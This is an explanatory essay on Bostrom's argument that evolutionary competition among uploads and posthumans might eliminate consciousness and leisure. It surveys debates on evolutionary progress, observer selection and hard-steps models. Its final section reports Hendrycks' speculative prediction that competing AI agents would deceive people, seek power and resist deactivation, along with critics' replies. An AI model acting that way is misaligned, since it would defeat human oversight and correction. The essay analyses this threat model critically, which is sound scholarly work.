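# Could evolutionary competition among posthumans select away consciousness and leisure?

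## The argument and the ideas it rests on

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) argues that competition among the minds of the far future could gradually eliminate consciousness and leisure. He describes a society that is rich, technologically advanced and full of structures smarter and more intricate than anything alive today, but that contains nobody whose life matters. Its wealth would be useless because "there would be nobody there to benefit from it". Bostrom does not predict this outcome, but he claims that nobody has good grounds for confidence that it will not happen. If the world is heading that way, he argues, only a world order with a single top decision-maker could reliably prevent it.

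### The concepts

An upload is a mind that runs on a computer as a detailed emulation of a particular human brain. In the procedure Bostrom sketches, technicians would freeze a brain, slice it and scan the slices at high resolution. Software would then rebuild a three-dimensional map of the neurons, their connections and the strengths of those connections, and a large enough computer would run models of all the neurons together. In an earlier paper, *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) assumes that a successful transfer would preserve the person's memories, skills, values and consciousness. The upload of a retired violinist, for example, would remember her concerts and miss her violin. Because an upload is software, someone could also quickly make a thousand copies of her.

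A posthuman is a biological or digital descendant of humanity whose capacities far exceed those of present humans. One example would be a person who lived for many centuries and could master in an afternoon a subject that now takes a scholar's whole career. Another would be an uploaded human mind that had been greatly enhanced. The word describes only abilities, so a posthuman may or may not be kind or playful.

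Natural selection operates wherever the members of a population differ, pass their differences on, and multiply at different rates because of them. For example, some bacteria in an infection carry a gene that protects them from an antibiotic. They survive treatment and pass the gene on, and after a few rounds most of the bacteria are resistant. These conditions don't require genes or cells, so self-copying software could meet them too. Biologists call a type's rate of multiplication its fitness, and even a small advantage in fitness can let one type largely replace another without attacking it. Suppose one type multiplies by 1.10 in every period and another by 1.09, and the slower type begins with 99 members for every one of the faster. The ratio of faster to slower grows by a factor of 1.10/1.09 each period, so after about a thousand periods there are 99 of the faster type for every one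 of the slower.

The fitness function is the rule that determines how fast each type multiplies. It depends partly on nature and partly on society's laws, taxes and customs. Fitness in this sense is unrelated to merit. Bostrom points out that if a plague killed every mammal on Earth, the pathogen would have proved fitter than the mammals, but nobody would think this a good outcome.

A system is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be that system. A person who touches a hot stove feels pain. A smoke alarm also reacts to heat and smoke, often sooner than a person would, but presumably feels nothing. Bostrom worries that very capable systems might also lack consciousness. In his view, whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon makes no fundamental moral difference, so a world of happy uploads would not trouble him.

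People value some activities as means and others for their own sake. Someone who walks to the station to catch a train would gladly skip the walk, but the same person may walk in the hills on Sunday because they enjoy it. Bostrom lists humour, love, art, dancing, philosophy, friendship and sport among the things people enjoy for their own sake. He calls agents eudaemonic, from the Greek word for flourishing, if they are conscious and pursue some activities for their own sake. In his argument, they compete with fitness-maximizers, agents whose traits serve only their own survival, growth and copying.

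### From an essay to a paper

Bostrom had already asked in *Predictions from Philosophy?* (1997, modified until September 1998) whether advanced civilizations might all move towards a small number of end states, which he called attractors. He picked six candidate goals "out of the hat", without subscribing to any of them: maximal pleasure, the average of what present humans would want to want, maximal or especially deep consciousness, maximal reproduction, practical utility such as safety and computing power, and annihilation. He more or less anticipated the later paper in a bracketed question beside maximal reproduction, which he nicknamed "Darwinism", asking whether one could argue for this end state on Darwinian grounds if several systems of value were competing. He also cited there a 1994 article by the economist Robin Hanson on what would happen if uploads came before other thinking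 machines.

In the same passage, Bostrom wrote that golf is not a basic value, since golfers presumably play for fun and would not insist on playing if direct stimulation of the brain gave them much more of it. This seems slightly at odds with his 2004 paper, which includes games and sport among the things whose disappearance would leave the world "radically impoverished". There may be no contradiction, since the later paper refers to the *enjoyment* of such things for its own sake, but by then he was worried about losing more than pleasure.

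A draft was circulating by May 2001. The 2002 paper cites it and outlines it in an appendix as a chain of eleven links, which Bostrom offered as a "suggestive narrative" and expressly not as a rigorous proof. Michael Wilson (2004) quotes Bostrom's announcement that the essay, half-written since 2001, was finally complete, in *Re: The Future of Human Evolution*, a message of 1 October to SL4, a mailing list about superhuman artificial intelligence.

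The paper appeared the same year in *Death and Anti-Death*, a collection that Charles Tandy edited for Ria University Press. Bostrom thanked Hanson, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had proposed an early form of digital money, and Rebecca Roache, a philosopher who later wrote with him on the ethics of human enhancement. The 1997 essay also acknowledges Dai and Hanson. Bostrom kept revising the paper after publication, and the version on his website cites works from as late as 2009.

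### Why a whimper

The 2002 paper is best known for the idea of an existential risk, meaning one whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life from Earth or drastically and permanently reduce its potential. Bostrom sorted these outcomes into four classes. The first, a bang, is a relatively sudden extinction, such as one caused by an engineered virus. In the second, a crunch, humanity survives but never becomes posthuman, perhaps because it cannot rebuild after a collapse. In the third, a shriek, some form of posthumanity arrives but realizes only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable, as might happen if one power-hungry upload took over and arranged the world to its own taste.

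In a whimper, a posthuman civilization arises and then evolves, gradually but irrevocably, until the things we value have vanished or survive only as a tiny fraction of what they could have been. The evolutionary scenario fits this category because it could unfold while technology works and the economy grows, with no particular day on which the disaster happens. Bostrom sets aside futures in which evolution leads back to simpler forms, so complexity keeps rising throughout his scenarios.

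Bostrom left one whimper, conquest by extraterrestrials, to posterity, but he saw the evolutionary one as a more immediate concern because choices in the near term might settle which path civilization takes. Such a process could be difficult or impossible to halt once it had begun. The 2004 paper adds that the "long run" might itself be short if uploads reproduce very quickly. It is less clear how likely he thought the evolutionary whimper was. In 2002 he wrote that it would be misguided to put the total chance of existential disaster below 25 percent, but he gave no separate figure for this whimper, saying only that its probability seemed significant.

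Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, replaced the four earlier classes of existential risk with human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realization and subsequent ruination. Flawed realization means that humanity reaches mature technology in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed. As an example, he cites the 2004 paper for a wealthy future whose machines lack consciousness. But those machines lack it because of how they were built. Harmful competition among machine intelligences appears separately, as one way a good beginning might decay. A civilization could therefore reach the unconscious future of the 2004 paper without the competition that produces it there.

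### The argument in six premises

Bostrom does not number his steps in the 2004 paper. The following is a reconstruction, in fewer links than his appendix of 2002.

1. Past progress does not assure future progress. The rise from single cells to people may owe a good deal to luck, and even a trend that was bound to hold until now could end. Bostrom calls the opposite belief, that the record gives good grounds to expect evolution to keep leading in desirable directions, the Panglossian view, after the incurable optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*.

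2. Selection would act on posthuman minds. Uploads and artificial minds would differ from one another, hand their traits on to copies, and multiply at different rates. Because copying takes almost no time, selection could change such a population far faster than it changes animals.

3. Consciousness and leisure might lower fitness. Minds might gain by handing their functions over to specialized modules that feel nothing, or conscious minds might gain by doing nothing but work.

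4. Less fit agents would die out or lose share, and either is a disaster. Eudaemonic agents could lose everything they have. Or they could survive, even in undiminished numbers, while fitness-maximizers took the space, sunlight and matter that might have supported more worthwhile lives.

5. Markets and exact copying would not prevent it. Property rights can fail, the values of agents and their descendants can drift, and everyone can leave it to someone else to pay for keeping eudaemonic life in existence. Exact copying stops random errors, but minds also change by learning and by enhancement, and the first generation may include fitness-maximizers already.

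6. Only a changed fitness function would prevent it, and only a singleton could maintain one. Taxes, subsidies and laws could make eudaemonic traits pay. A state that adopted such policies alone would fall behind rivals that did not. A singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, would have no rivals.

Bostrom concludes that if future competition would eliminate eudaemonic life by default, humanity can avoid a lasting existential disaster only by taking control of its own evolution, which requires a singleton. He writes that "we have no strong reason either for or against" the assumption that competition would have this effect.

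If premise 3 used "would" instead of "might", the argument would be a forecast, which Bostrom declines to make. Premise 1 does not support that stronger claim, because it only removes a reason for thinking the bad outcome unlikely, without giving a reason for thinking it likely. A critic could therefore disagree with him in two ways. Showing that consciousness and play will remain evolutionarily advantageous would leave the conditional intact but give nobody reason to act on it. Finding a flaw in premise 4, 5 or 6, such as a way for independent powers to protect eudaemonic life without a singleton, would undermine the conditional itself, however bad the outcome would be without intervention.

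The first readers focused on premise 3. In the SL4 exchange that Wilson's message records, Jeff Medina argued that engineers would gain nothing of value by removing felt experience from a mind, since blind people are no fitter than the sighted. Wilson answered that human subjectivity comes with bias and poor self-knowledge, and that an agent designed without it would reach its goals more efficiently. Medina's example is weak because blindness takes away information as well as experience. Wilson's reply shows at most that bias and poor self-knowledge are disadvantages, but a mind might lose both and still feel things. Neither could point to an actual mind of the kind in dispute.

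Another member, Sebastian Hagen, wrote that turning himself into an all-work mind might be among the first things he did after uploading. His remark is some evidence for Bostrom's assumption, made in support of premise 5, that at least some living people would make that choice. A single remark from a list of enthusiasts is weak evidence about people in general, but the premise requires only a few such people, provided that they copy themselves freely.

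Bostrom's position hardened between the two versions. In the 2002 appendix, he wrote that if agents kept their hobbies and only lost share, the result "may or may not" be a whimper, depending on how much potential was wasted, and that a singleton "may be" the only way out. In 2004 he treated the loss of share as a disaster and argued that only a singleton could rein in evolution. He still left open whether the bad outcome is the default. He added that even if it is, and a singleton is the only remedy, that would not settle which policies make sense now, because a singleton that reduced this risk could increase others, including the risk of a permanent, global oppressive regime.

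## Does evolution tend toward progress?

People who hold the Panglossian view can point out that, over more than three billion years, evolution led from single cells to animals that write books. Many thinkers have concluded that evolution tends to make things better. This belief, evolutionary progressivism, combines the claims that living things become more complex, that they become more intelligent or more conscious, and that life becomes more valuable.

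These claims need different kinds of evidence. A palaeontologist can test for rising complexity after choosing something to count, such as the number of kinds of cell in a body. Brain size gives a rough guide to the intelligence of extinct animals, but consciousness leaves no fossils. The claim about value depends on a judgment of what is good, so fossils cannot settle it. *A Simple Model of Unbounded Evolutionary Versatility as a Largest-Scale Trend* likewise divides the idea of progress into two claims, that there is a large-scale trend and that the trend is good. Only the first is a scientific question. The biologist Daniel McShea, whose survey the paper cites, found eight serious candidates for such a trend, which do not include intelligence, consciousness or value: entropy, energy intensiveness, evolutionary versatility, developmental depth, structural depth, adaptedness, size and complexity.

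### From Spencer to *Nonzero*

Herbert Spencer, the Victorian philosopher who coined the phrase "survival of the fittest", thought that stars, organisms and societies all develop from the simple and uniform to the complex and varied. He also regarded more evolved conduct as better conduct. In the twentieth century the biologist Julian Huxley explained progress in Darwinian terms. According to the philosophy blog Extinct (2023), he considered the general improvement that natural selection brings the most important thing about evolution. Extinct reports that the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould also believed in improvement early in his career. Gould later became the best-known opponent of the idea.

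Robert Wright, an American journalist, revived progressivism in his book *Nonzero*, which a reviewer in the London Review of Books called "a truly Spencerian paean to progress". Wright argues mainly from game theory that evolution and human history keep producing more non-zero-sum games. Both sides can gain in such games, whereas in a zero-sum game one side gains only what the other loses. In a summary for the website Metanexus, he suggests that this direction may even point to a larger purpose. *Evolution's Hidden Purpose*, by the political theorist Francis Fukuyama, notes that Wright expects it to lead to cooperation on a planetary scale, and Bostrom uses that part of the book for his own purposes. The transhumanist philosopher Max More had a related confidence in unplanned social order.

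Julian Huxley's grandfather, Thomas Henry Huxley, a prominent defender of Darwin, had rejected the moral part of progressivism in 1893. In his lecture "Evolution and Ethics", he argued that the struggle for existence, part of what he called the cosmic process, "has no sort of relation to moral ends", and that a society makes ethical progress by combating the cosmic process. A writer in The Spectator objected the same month that evolution had produced moral obligations just as it had produced the falcon's beak, so Huxley should have written "modifying" instead of "combating". In his own *Evolution and Ethics* (1898), the philosopher John Dewey saw signs in the lecture that Huxley had not really abandoned his earlier evolutionary convictions.

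The objection is right about where morality came from, but this doesn't show that selection will keep favouring it. The Spectator's word fits Bostrom's remedy better than Huxley's, because changing the fitness function is a way of modifying selection.

G. E. Moore, a Cambridge philosopher, attacked Spencer's inference in *Principia Ethica* (1903). He argued that "more evolved" and "better" mean different things, so someone who knows that a type of conduct is more evolved can still sensibly ask whether it is good. He did not deny that what is more evolved might also be better, but he thought this needed its own argument. His criticism would stand even if every biologist agreed that complexity and intelligence tend to rise.

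### The drunkard and the wall

Biologists don't agree on that. "There is no progress in evolution," according to Gould (2001), in *The Pattern of Life's History*. He accepted that the most complex creatures alive today are far more complex than those of three billion years ago, but he thought this could happen without any tendency towards complexity. His argument, which he developed at length in the book *Full House* (1996), goes like this:

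1. Life had to begin close to the minimum complexity that a living thing can have. Gould called this limit the left wall.
2. Lineages then changed in both directions, and many became simpler.
3. A lineage near the wall had little room to become simpler, so the range of complexity could spread only away from the wall.
4. The most complex creature alive therefore became more complex over time, and the average rose too, although no force favoured complexity.

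Gould compared this to a drunkard staggering along a pavement with a wall on one side. Suppose a thousand drunkards start at the wall and take a hundred steps each, as likely to step towards it as away from it, except that at the wall they can only step away. On average they end up about eight steps from the wall, and the farthest is probably about thirty steps away, but the area next to the wall is still the most crowded. *The Evolution of Life on the Earth* (1994) compares bacteria, which were the most common form of life at the beginning and still are, to the drunkards near the wall, and humans to the few who end up far from it.

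McShea proposed ways to tell whether a trend is passive or driven. *Evolutionary Trends* explains that, in his terms, a trend is passive if the forces acting on lineages point in more than one direction, and driven if they mostly point the same way. In a driven trend, the simplest members of a group should also become more complex. Another test compares an ancestor of middling complexity, well away from the wall of minimum complexity, with its descendants. If the trend is passive, about as many descendants will be simpler as more complex. The ancestor can't be near the wall, because its descendants would then tend to be more complex in either case. McShea also proposed checking whether the members of a branch that lies wholly away from the wall still tend towards complexity.

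Because bacteria survive, life as a whole fails the first test. Gould also reported two early studies of particular groups, McShea's of the backbones of mammals and George Boyajian's of the seams in the shells of ammonites, extinct relatives of the squid. Neither found a tendency towards greater complexity. These studies cover only two body parts, and backbones are weak evidence about brains. Fifteen years later, Yaeger (2009), in *How Evolution Guides Complexity*, wrote that attempts to find such trends in fossils had produced "mixed results at best". Miconi (2008), in *Evolution and Complexity*, concluded that complexity does have a direction in evolution, but that a passive trend explains it best.

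Wright (1999), in *The Accidental Creationist*, replied that Gould had overlooked arms races. The bombardier beetle mixes two chemicals stored separately in its body to spray attackers with a scalding liquid. It could only have evolved this weapon after predators had evolved ways of eating beetles, and skunks have since evolved a way of making the beetle discharge its spray harmlessly. Gould had argued that selection merely tracks local environments, which change at random as seas rise and fall. Wright answered that other organisms make up much of any creature's environment and that their average complexity has grown, so a species that adapts to them is tracking something that moves in a definite direction.

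Wright's best evidence comes from Harry Jerison's study of fossil mammal brains. In North America, over tens of millions of years, the brains of carnivores and of the herbivores they hunted grew relative to their bodies. Comparable herbivores in South America, which faced no such predators, showed almost no such growth. An arms race would produce this pattern, though it is only one comparison between two continents. Wright complained that Gould's two books on the evolution of complexity never mention arms races, but Gould had allowed in his 1994 article that they can make a trend locally predictable once it has started. Wright and Gould therefore disagree about how much of life's history arms races explain.

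Reviewing Gould's *Full House* in 1997, Richard Dawkins argued that a lineage progresses when it accumulates features that work together to suit its way of life. An eye takes many small improvements, each of which selection keeps because it helps, and a random walk would never assemble one. Dawkins rejected Gould's measure of progress, complexity, as human-centred.

Gould and Dawkins could both be right, because a trend can be passive for life as a whole and driven within each lineage. *Evolutionary Trends* illustrates this with an example in which selection strongly pushes some lineages towards greater complexity and others towards less, so that together they merely spread out from the minimum level of complexity. But progress in Dawkins's sense gives little reassurance about the future. A parasite that became steadily better at exploiting its host would be progressing in this sense, as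 would a population of fitness-maximizers that became better at copying themselves.

### What survivors can learn from having survived

Bostrom accepts that the record shows a trend towards complexity, knowledge, consciousness and coordination, and unlike Gould he is willing to call it progress. His first objection to the Panglossian view is that much of this progress may have been luck, and that humans are badly placed to tell whether it was.

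Humanity's record of evolutionary success is subject to an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only those in a position to observe evidence can see it. Bostrom asks us to suppose that on 99.9 percent of the planets where life emerged, it died out before anyone could wonder about their origins. The inhabitants of the remaining 0.1 percent would look back on an unbroken record of success, as humans do. They would see the same record if life nearly always succeeded.

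Suppose a million planets have life. Life would produce observers on 1,000 of them under Bostrom's pessimistic hypothesis and on 900,000 under an optimistic one. A visitor who picked one of the million at random and found observers there would have strong evidence for the optimistic hypothesis, because this result is 900 times as likely if it is true. But the planet's inhabitants could not have found themselves on a planet without observers. They were certain to see a history of success under either hypothesis, so if they began with even odds, they should still have even odds after seeing it.

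This reasoning works only if there are enough planets for observers to be likely on both hypotheses. If only one planet had life, the existence of anyone would favour optimism. There are probably enough planets, since Bostrom gave an estimate in 1997 of about 10^20 habitable ones in the visible universe. More contentiously, some philosophers think people should treat their own existence as evidence that there are many observers. If so, the factor of 900 applies again and the record supports optimism. Bostrom rejected this principle in his book *Anthropic Bias* (2002), partly because it would allow someone to become almost certain, by reasoning alone, that the universe contains an enormous population. His first objection is weaker for anyone who accepts the principle.

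### Was intelligence likely?

Bostrom writes that only careful study of the details of evolutionary history could overcome the selection effect. The useful details are those that would probably differ between a planet where evolution succeeded easily and one where it succeeded by luck.

Innovations that evolved several times are useful evidence about progress because they don't all come from our own lineage. Humans had to descend from a lineage that succeeded, but they could have existed without clever octopuses. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris argued in *Life's Solution* (2003) that evolution keeps arriving at similar answers to similar problems, so something like humans was to be expected once life had begun. Eyes that form images evolved perhaps forty times. Crows use tools, and so do octopuses, whose last common ancestor with mammals was presumably a tiny marine worm. These examples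 all come from animals, so they suggest that intelligence is fairly easy to reach from a simple animal, but not that animals were easy to reach from bacteria. Gould thought even the later stages could easily have gone differently, and listed four events without which humans would not exist, including the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. Wright replied that humans were lucky in the way a lottery winner is, but that some species was bound to become highly intelligent, just as a lottery is bound to have a winner.

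The timing of events offers another way round the selection effect. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans appeared roughly halfway through the Sun's expected life of ten billion years. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than that, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger Earth. It would be an odd coincidence if it usually took about as long as a star lasts, because biology and the physics of stars have little to do with each other. Carter preferred the view that intelligence usually takes much longer than a star lasts, so that it appears on very few planets and tends to appear late on those. He explained this by one or two "hard steps" that are essential to the evolution of intelligence but unlikely to happen in the time available. His later paper *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) contrasts this view with the opinion that intelligent life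 arises wherever it can.

Suppose that intelligence requires *n* hard steps in order and that a planet remains habitable for a time *T*. On the rare planets where all the steps happen, they are evenly spaced on average, with step *m* at *mT*/(*n* + 1), however unlikely each step was. With four steps, the last one happens on average four-fifths of the way through. Andrew Watson notes in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (2025) that Earth will probably remain habitable for only five or six billion years in total. Humans therefore arrived about four-fifths of the way through, which fits four hard steps.

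Watson revised the model because some steps take a long time to have their full effect. Cyanobacteria evolved photosynthesis that releases oxygen about half a billion years before oxygen built up in the air. Complex cells, the kind found in animals and plants, appeared more than a billion years before the changes that led to large animals. If these delays total *D*, and the next hard step cannot happen during them, the last step falls on average at (*nT* + *D*)/(*n* + 1). With *D* at 1.5 billion years, the best fit is between two and three steps. One is the appearance of humans, and Watson's candidates for the others are oxygen-releasing photosynthesis and the complex cell.

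In the same year, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, questioned whether there were any hard steps. They examined five popular candidates: the origin of life, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. The main reason for thinking each of these improbable is that it seems to have happened only once, but Mills and colleagues offer two other explanations for why it would seem so.

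An evolutionary innovation may appear to have happened only once because evidence of other cases has disappeared. The amoeba *Paulinella chromatophora* acquired its own photosynthetic structures from bacteria about 90 to 140 million years ago, long after the ancestors of plants had done something similar. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If the same thing had happened in a small group a billion years earlier and the group had died out, scientists would probably never have found out. Another possible explanation is that the first organisms to evolve an innovation prevented others from doing so. The first organisms to release oxygen may have outcompeted any others that were beginning to do so, and the oxygen they released destroyed the conditions in which life had begun.

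Humans may also have arrived late because the air previously held too little oxygen. Mills and colleagues estimate that humans need air with at least 53 to 59 percent of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently. The atmosphere seems to have reached that level reliably only about 400 million years ago, so Earth has been fit for humans for roughly the last 9 percent of its history. This also weakens Gould's argument that the three billion years before the first animals are a sign that evolution has no general drive towards complexity, though he admitted that a lack of oxygen might explain the delay.

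Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, and Watson allows that their alternative is defensible. Watson counts it in the model's favour that the hard steps appear evenly spaced through Earth's history, but this evidence is weaker than it looks because he also requires good candidates to be well spaced. The alternative proposed by Mills and colleagues depends on the atmosphere having changed in a fairly predictable way. They acknowledge that if the rise of oxygen was a fluke, a version of the hard-steps model would survive.

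The last stretch of human evolution is just as hard to interpret. Bostrom argued in 1997 that the change from humanlike apes to civilized humans must have been easy, because it took only about two million years. Watson counts the appearance of humans as a hard step, because he sees no reason a technological species could not have arisen at any time in the past 500 million years. These views are compatible if the hard part was the evolution of humanlike apes, but neither settles how likely intelligence was at the outset.

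Other planets could provide better evidence. Bostrom pointed out that if life began independently on both Mars and Earth, it must have begun on a great many planets, so the obstacle to intelligence would have to come at a later stage. Scientists would need to show that the two origins were independent, because rocks might have carried bacteria between the planets. Oxygen in a planet's air would be better evidence about the later stages. Watson expects astronomers to find few or no planets where living things maintain oxygen-rich air, while Mills and colleagues expect such planets to be common among Earth-like planets that are old enough. Oxygen alone would not settle the question, because it can build up without life, but finding it together with gases such as methane would be strong evidence against Watson.

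### Why a likely past would not secure the future

Bostrom's second objection does not depend on the outcome of that search. He argues that even if the rise of intelligence from simple replicators was robust and almost inevitable, this would give no strong grounds for thinking that the good trend will continue.

Even a trend with dependable causes lasts only as long as those causes do, as the model proposed by Mills and colleagues illustrates. In their account, humans became likely when the air contained enough oxygen, but oxygen will eventually decline again. They expect the major groups of organisms to die out in roughly the reverse order of their appearance, and the last life on Earth to disappear between half a billion and one and a half billion years from now. If so, the causes that made complex life likely also make its end predictable. Posthumans might not need to breathe, so this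 is not a forecast about them.

Bostrom is more interested in futures where complexity keeps rising and value falls. This can happen because selection depends on how many copies a type leaves, not on what its life is like. Sometimes experience helps a type reproduce. An animal that feels pain, for example, may avoid injuries that would have killed it. But complexity can also rise without making any life better. If the bombardier beetle and its predators keep improving their weapons and defences for another million years, both may become more complex while the beetles get eaten as often as before.

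A whole can even become more complex while its parts lose abilities. McShea (2016), in *Three Trends in the History of Life*, argues that organisms gained levels of organization and kinds of parts, while the parts at the lowest level became simpler and less autonomous. He calls this "machinification". Most cells in an animal, for example, can no longer feed themselves or start their own line of descendants, as their single-celled ancestors could. Cells presumably have no experiences to lose, but if the parts had been creatures whose lives mattered, the same increase in complexity might have been a terrible loss.

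The progressivist's best reply is to explain why valuable things evolved, rather than just extrapolate from past trends. Wright does this for love. Natural selection favours animals that help relatives, who carry many of the same genes, and animals that help others who will reciprocate. Both kinds of altruism have evolved many times. Vampire bats, for example, give blood to hungry companions, who later return the favour. In humans, such altruism brought affection and empathy, and Wright concludes that such feelings were likely to evolve. If he is right, there is some reason to expect warmth to develop wherever creatures meet repeatedly, remember one another and gain by helping.

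This reply is much stronger than an appeal to the record, and it gives some reason for hope about posthumans who live in such conditions. However, the theory explains why animals help each other, not why humans feel something when they help. Nobody knows whether a bat feels affection. Cooperation might survive without affection among posthumans who secured it by other means. The same process also produced hatred, as Wright admits when he writes that "among the things we do for loved ones is hate their enemies". To rely on his explanation, a progressivist would have to show that competition among posthumans would still reward kindness, and that their kindness would still involve feeling.

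## Would natural selection act on copied and designed minds?

Competition would favor or disfavor any posthuman trait, including kindness, only if natural selection acted on posthumans. The geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions in *The Units of Selection* (1970). In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of its kind.

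1. Variation: individuals differ in their bodies or behaviour.
2. Differential fitness: different types survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Heredity: parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to future generations.

Lewontin thought this reasoning applied at every level of biological organization.

Uploads would easily meet all three conditions. Uploads of different people would differ as much as the people did, and a copy would resemble its original far more closely than a child resembles a parent. Some would surely copy themselves more than others. A programmer who was in demand and liked the company of her copies might run ten thousand of them, while her neighbour might be horrified by the idea of even one.

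Minds made of modules are a harder case. Bostrom imagines uploads hiring these separable parts to do their arithmetic or choose their words. The modules would meet the conditions for natural selection, since firms would offer rival versions and run more copies of the popular ones. But a mind that rented its modules from a dozen firms might never reproduce as a whole. If the next customer chose a different dozen, selection would act strongly on the modules and hardly at all on the combination, unless someone copied a successful combination as a unit.

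### Copying without errors

Computers can copy software exactly, so selection might run out of variation. Even cells copy DNA very accurately. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, cite an estimate of at most one mutation per ten billion letters, which is less than one each time a human cell copies its six billion letters. Bostrom thinks advanced beings could use several methods to reduce copying errors to a negligible level.

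One method is an error-correcting code, which stores extra information so that a computer can detect and repair damage. The simplest code stores every bit three times and reads back the majority value. If each stored bit has an independent one-in-a-million chance of flipping, the majority value is wrong about three times in a trillion.

Another method, which Bostrom takes from the engineer Eric Drexler, is to encrypt the instructions of tiny self-copying machines. A small change in a gene often changes an animal slightly, and occasionally improves it. But if a machine has to decrypt its instructions before using them, a small change in the encrypted text can turn them into gibberish. Such a machine would produce either exact copies or broken ones, so selection would have no working variants to favor. For uploads, technicians could compare each copy with the original several times before running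 it.

These methods stop new variation but do nothing about the variation that already exists. Suppose a population of a million uploads includes one who copies herself every month, her copies do the same, and nobody else makes any. After twenty months there are 1,048,576 of her, more than everyone else combined, even though every copy was perfect. Bostrom assumes that some people already alive would copy themselves freely and give up leisure. Exact copying could not protect anyone until those people were gone from the population, and he sees no practical and ethical way to bring that about.

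Identical copies also share their weaknesses. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) makes this point about AI systems. Instances of one model run on the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so a single flaw can affect all of them at once. In the paper's mathematical model, the winning type has the highest expected logarithm of growth, and it may not be the type that leaves the most successors on average. Suppose risky work leaves each worker with three successors in a good year and none in a bad year, while safe work always leaves one, with good and bad years equally likely. Risky work leaves 1.5 successors on average, but a lineage that always took the risk would die out in the first bad year. If each member takes the risk with probability *f*, the lineage multiplies by 1 + 2*f* in good years and 1 − *f* in bad ones. It grows fastest when *f* is one quarter,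 by about 6 percent a year. Selection among exact copies might therefore favour some caution over the highest average number of successors.

### New types of mind

Bostrom also argues that exact copying might not be enough because minds change for reasons other than copying errors. Combining modules from different minds might have unexpected effects. An enhancement might interact badly with a mind's existing abilities. A playful young upload might become obsessed with work after two centuries of ordinary growth, or read something that convinced her leisure was a vice.

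Learning matters more for uploads than for animals because copying a mind copies whatever it has learned. A blacksmith's children aren't born with the skill he learned at the forge, but a copy of an uploaded blacksmith would have it. Biologists call the inheritance of acquired characteristics Lamarckian, after Darwin's predecessor Jean-Baptiste Lamarck. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) applies the term to AI development when later models inherit improvements that earlier ones learned.

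Bostrom doubts that anyone could prevent all these changes without banning enhancement, individual experiments and social reorganization. He calls the result a "fossilized world" and considers it undesirable in itself. He would still support cheap and ethical measures, such as laws against building powerful AI systems hostile to human values, to address particular dangers, but only to supplement other remedies.

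Some changes would go the other way, as when a mind that only worked took up the piano. Bostrom allows that eudaemonic life could last if at least as much change ran towards it as away from it. But if all-work minds multiplied faster, change towards eudaemonic life would also have to offset their faster growth. Suppose they multiply 1 percent faster per period than eudaemonic minds, and no eudaemonic mind becomes all-work. About 1 percent of all-work minds would have to convert each period to stop them from spreading. If only half a percent converted, they would level off at about half the population. However, some all-work minds would be less likely to convert than others, and selection would favour those.

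In an endnote, Bostrom suggests that people could protect their values with "safety pacts". Before modifying yourself, you would give agents you trust the power to reverse the modification if they believed it had changed you in a way you would not have approved of beforehand. An upload could appoint a copy of herself. For example, she could make the copy before improving her memory, then have the copy watch her for a month. If she lost interest in her friends, the copy could change her back.

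A pact like this could help people who want to keep their values, but slow changes might go unnoticed until the month was over. A series of enhancements could also go wrong even if each one passed inspection. If the overseer were always a copy of the latest version, each overseer might approve a small step, although the original upload would have rejected the combined change. If the original remained the overseer, she might not understand the mind she was judging after enough enhancements. The pact also would not stop people who want to become all-work minds, since they could choose an overseer who agreed with them, or none.

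### Hendrycks and the evolution of AI

Designed AI systems offer a more direct test of whether selection acts on artificial minds. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety made the best-known argument that it does. He wrote mainly about future agents that would make decisions with little supervision, and argued that they would meet Lewontin's conditions.

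Hendrycks expected variation because companies, armies and individuals would adapt AI systems to different purposes. He called heredity "retention", and thought it required only that each generation resemble the last. Developers reuse code, data and designs, and one system can imitate another, so a model trained from scratch still inherits something. Fitness would differ because customers would adopt some systems more than others and competitors would copy the successful ones. He compared this to Microsoft replacing Internet Explorer with a browser based on the same underlying technology as Google's rival browser, Chrome.

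Hendrycks predicted that competition would push companies to hand over more and more decisions to AI, and that agents with weaker constraints would generally do better. An agent that must never break the law has fewer options than one that must only avoid getting caught. He expected the most successful agents to deceive people, seek power and resist deactivation. He called such behaviour selfish because it spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. He also thought AI could evolve quickly, since many generations might pass within minutes. He presented this scenario as speculative and proposed ways to prevent it, including carefully designed goals and institutions that encourage cooperation.

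Hendrycks feared that humans would lose control of their future to selfish machines. Bostrom's worry is different, since a selfish machine might still be conscious and enjoy music. If Hendrycks is right, selection acts on designed minds, but we still wouldn't know whether it would remove the consciousness and leisure that Bostrom values.

### Breeding

In 2025, Boudry and Friederich accepted that AI systems may meet Lewontin's conditions, but denied that selfishness follows. They argued that Hendrycks used "natural selection" in a broad sense to show that the conditions apply, and in a narrow sense to predict selfishness. Lewontin's conditions cover any process in which some types reproduce more than others, including dog breeding. Selfishness is common in wild animals because no one chooses which of them reproduce. Breeders made many dogs meek and obedient by not letting aggressive ones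 breed.

People likewise choose which AI systems to develop, release and discontinue. GPT-5, for example, did not arise from GPT-4 competing with other models in the wild. Boudry and Friederich added that AI development also differs from natural selection because developers borrow ideas from rival lineages and make large changes on purpose. They also pointed out that competition doesn't always make technology more dangerous. Flying became much safer as airlines competed for passengers who cared about safety.

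Boudry and Friederich accepted that domesticated AI could be dangerous, since people breed fighting dogs and armies might want deadly machines. They agreed with Hendrycks that AI systems would be a grave danger if they began to compete and reproduce without human supervision. They compared this to domestic animals going feral.

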